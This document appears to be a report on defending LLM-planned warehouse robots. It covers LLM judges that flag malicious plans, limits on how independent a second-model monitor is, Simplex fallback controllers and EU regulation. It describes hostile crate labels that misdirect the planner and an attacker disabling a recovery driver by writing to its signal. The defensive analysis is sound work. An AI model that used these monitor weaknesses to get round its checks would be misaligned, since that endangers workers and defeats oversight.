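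The researchers made malicious versions of 750 ordinary household plans by inserting harmful behaviour into them. They measured precision, the share of flagged plans that were malicious, and recall, the share of malicious plans that the check flagged.

| Judge model | Whole plan at once: precision / recall | PROTEA, step by step: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% / 94.0% | 80.7% / 92.4% |
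| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% / 85.5% | 75.4% / 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% / 95.5% | 68.9% / 94.6% |

When these three models checked each step, they raised more false alarms and caught almost no additional attacks. They flagged actions such as walking towards a bin or throwing away clean towels. Step-by-step checking helped three other models. One of them, Phi-4, had caught only 50.7% of malicious plans when it judged whole plans. All six models are now old, so the method matters more than the exact scores.

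Precision can be misleading about how well a check would work in a warehouse, where almost all plans are safe. If the test had equal numbers of safe and malicious plans, Grok-3-mini's scores would mean that it wrongly refused about 7% of safe plans when judging whole plans and 43% when judging step by step. In a warehouse with 500 safe plans and one malicious plan a day, the 7% rate would produce about 36 false alarms a day. Roughly 97% of alarms would be false, and the staff would soon stop investigating them.

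Altaweel and colleagues did not test attacks adapted to PROTEA. They varied how widely the harmful steps were spread through a plan, but they did not rewrite plans that the judge had caught. Their demonstration on a real robot showed the robot carrying out a harmful plan, throwing away medicine, but did not show PROTEA preventing one.

### When a second model's check is independent

A second language model is an independent check if its chance of missing a bad plan is the same whether or not the attacker has fooled the planner:

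P(check misses | planner fooled) = P(check misses)

Using a model from another company as the judge helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on language tasks and found that together they were about as informative as two to two and a half independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge marks wrong answers as correct when it makes the same mistake, and tends to overrate weaker models, especially those from its own provider. For similar reasons, *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns against treating agreement between a judge and the model it judges as independent verification.

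These studies measured ordinary mistakes, not deliberate attacks. Against a hostile label, the second model's input probably matters more than which company made the model. RoboGuard used GPT-4o for both the planner and the check, but the check never received the user's request, so a jailbreak in that request couldn't reach it. A check that uses another company's model but reads the same label as the planner could be less independent of the planner than RoboGuard's check was.

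For the warehouse, a reasonably independent check would:

- receive the worker's request directly from the login system, not from the planner's summary
- read the plan but not the label, the camera image or the planner's explanation
- come from a different provider
- be unavailable to outsiders who want to practise against it

Even then, the planner and the check may share a source of error, such as a map that contains false data. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) gives the example of a safety model that predicts the next three seconds. Given a corrupted image, it predicts a clear path and approves a dangerous movement. The survey points out that text filters, rule checkers and predictive models fail under different assumptions, which is a good reason to combine them instead of adding more of the same kind.

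### A simple controller that can take over

Lui Sha proposed another approach, the Simplex design, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller runs the machine while a much simpler one stands by. Engineers have to show that the simple controller can recover from any state within a certain region and that a monitor will always switch to it before the machine leaves that region, but they don't have to prove that the complex controller is safe.

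For a warehouse robot approaching a stationary obstacle, the simple controller only has to brake. If the robot's speed is v, its reaction time is t, the monitor checks every T seconds and the robot brakes at rate a, the monitor has to switch when:

gap ≤ v(t + T) + v² ÷ 2a

At 1.5 m/s, with a 20-millisecond reaction time, a check every 50 milliseconds and braking at 3 m/s², the distance limit is 0.48 m. The monitor can enforce this limit whether the robot gets too close because of a bug, a stolen login or a hostile label. A safety-rated controller that stops the robot for a person serves much the same purpose.

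Sha was mainly concerned with faulty software. Defending against an attacker also requires that the complex software cannot tamper with the monitor, its sensors or the simple controller. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a driving simulation in which AI agents wrote programs to attack and defend a car. After the defenders added a recovery driver, the car reached its goal in all five matches. But an attacker could make the recovery driver disengage by writing to a signal it relied on.

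The design also needs a simple action that is safe, which a humanoid lacks because it has to keep balancing.

### Defences for the warehouse, in order of value

A sensible order for the warehouse starts with the defences that block the most dangerous paths at the lowest cost:

1. **Lock the safety-rated controller.** Only an authorised person on site should be able to change its settings. The update program and the cloud should have no way to write to them. This protects people from collisions even if every other defence fails.
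2. **Separate the robots' network.** The warehouse should also require a login for every control page, block traffic between robots and switch off Bluetooth setup after installation.
3. **Control the maintenance link.** Robots should accept only signed updates, one robot should get each update first, and technicians should connect only when someone on site opens a session.
4. **Check plans with simple rules.** The planner should choose from a short list of errands. Ordinary software should enforce rules such as "no cleaning products on food tables" and compare the crate and destination with the worker's request.
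5. **Use SROS2 with separate enclaves.** This limits an attacker who has taken over one program. It comes fifth because it takes a lot of work, and the separate network already keeps out most strangers. It should move up if the robots run a lot of software from outside suppliers.
6. **Add a second model for unusual plans.** Using it on every plan could produce too many false alarms.

A hostile crate label can still misdirect the robot. Suppose a worker says, "Put this crate where it belongs," and the label leads the planner to choose table 5, which is an allowed destination but the wrong one. The worker didn't name a table, so the plan can't be checked against the request. The trip breaks no rule and the robot drives at a safe speed, so those checks don't stop the delivery either.

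The warehouse could block most of this path by taking destinations from a stock database field that suppliers can't edit, or by having the robot ask the worker to confirm the destination. But one of the main reasons to use a language model is to handle vague requests, so the planner becomes less useful the more often the robot has to ask.

The maker can also still sign and send harmful software. The locked safety controller would limit the robot's speed and force, but the warehouse would have to trust the maker for everything else.

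### What standards and laws require

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition has one part for robot makers and another for the companies that build robots into working installations. Unlike the 2011 edition, it includes cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

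The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, the older Machinery Directive governs new machines. Most of the new duties fall on manufacturers, who must protect safety-related software and data from accidental or deliberate corruption. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and machines must record changes to their safety software. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for that modification. This could include a warehouse that connects its robot to a planner the manufacturer didn't anticipate, if the change creates a new hazard that requires extra protection.

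The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software that can connect to a network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main duties start on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to sell only products without known exploitable flaws, accept vulnerability reports and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. A company that turned researchers away, as Hypershell did, would break the law if it sold new products in the EU after that date.

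The Act also covers a manufacturer's own cloud services if the product needs them to work. It is less clear how far the Act covers a planner that the warehouse rents from an independent provider. None of the three sets a specific test for a language model's plans, so a manufacturer that met all of them would still have to decide how good a plan check needs to be.

A powerful enough quantum computer could break elliptic-curve keys like the ones SROS2 creates. If a robot will stay in service for many years, its maker needs to be able to replace its keys, certificates and signature checks with versions designed to resist such a computer.
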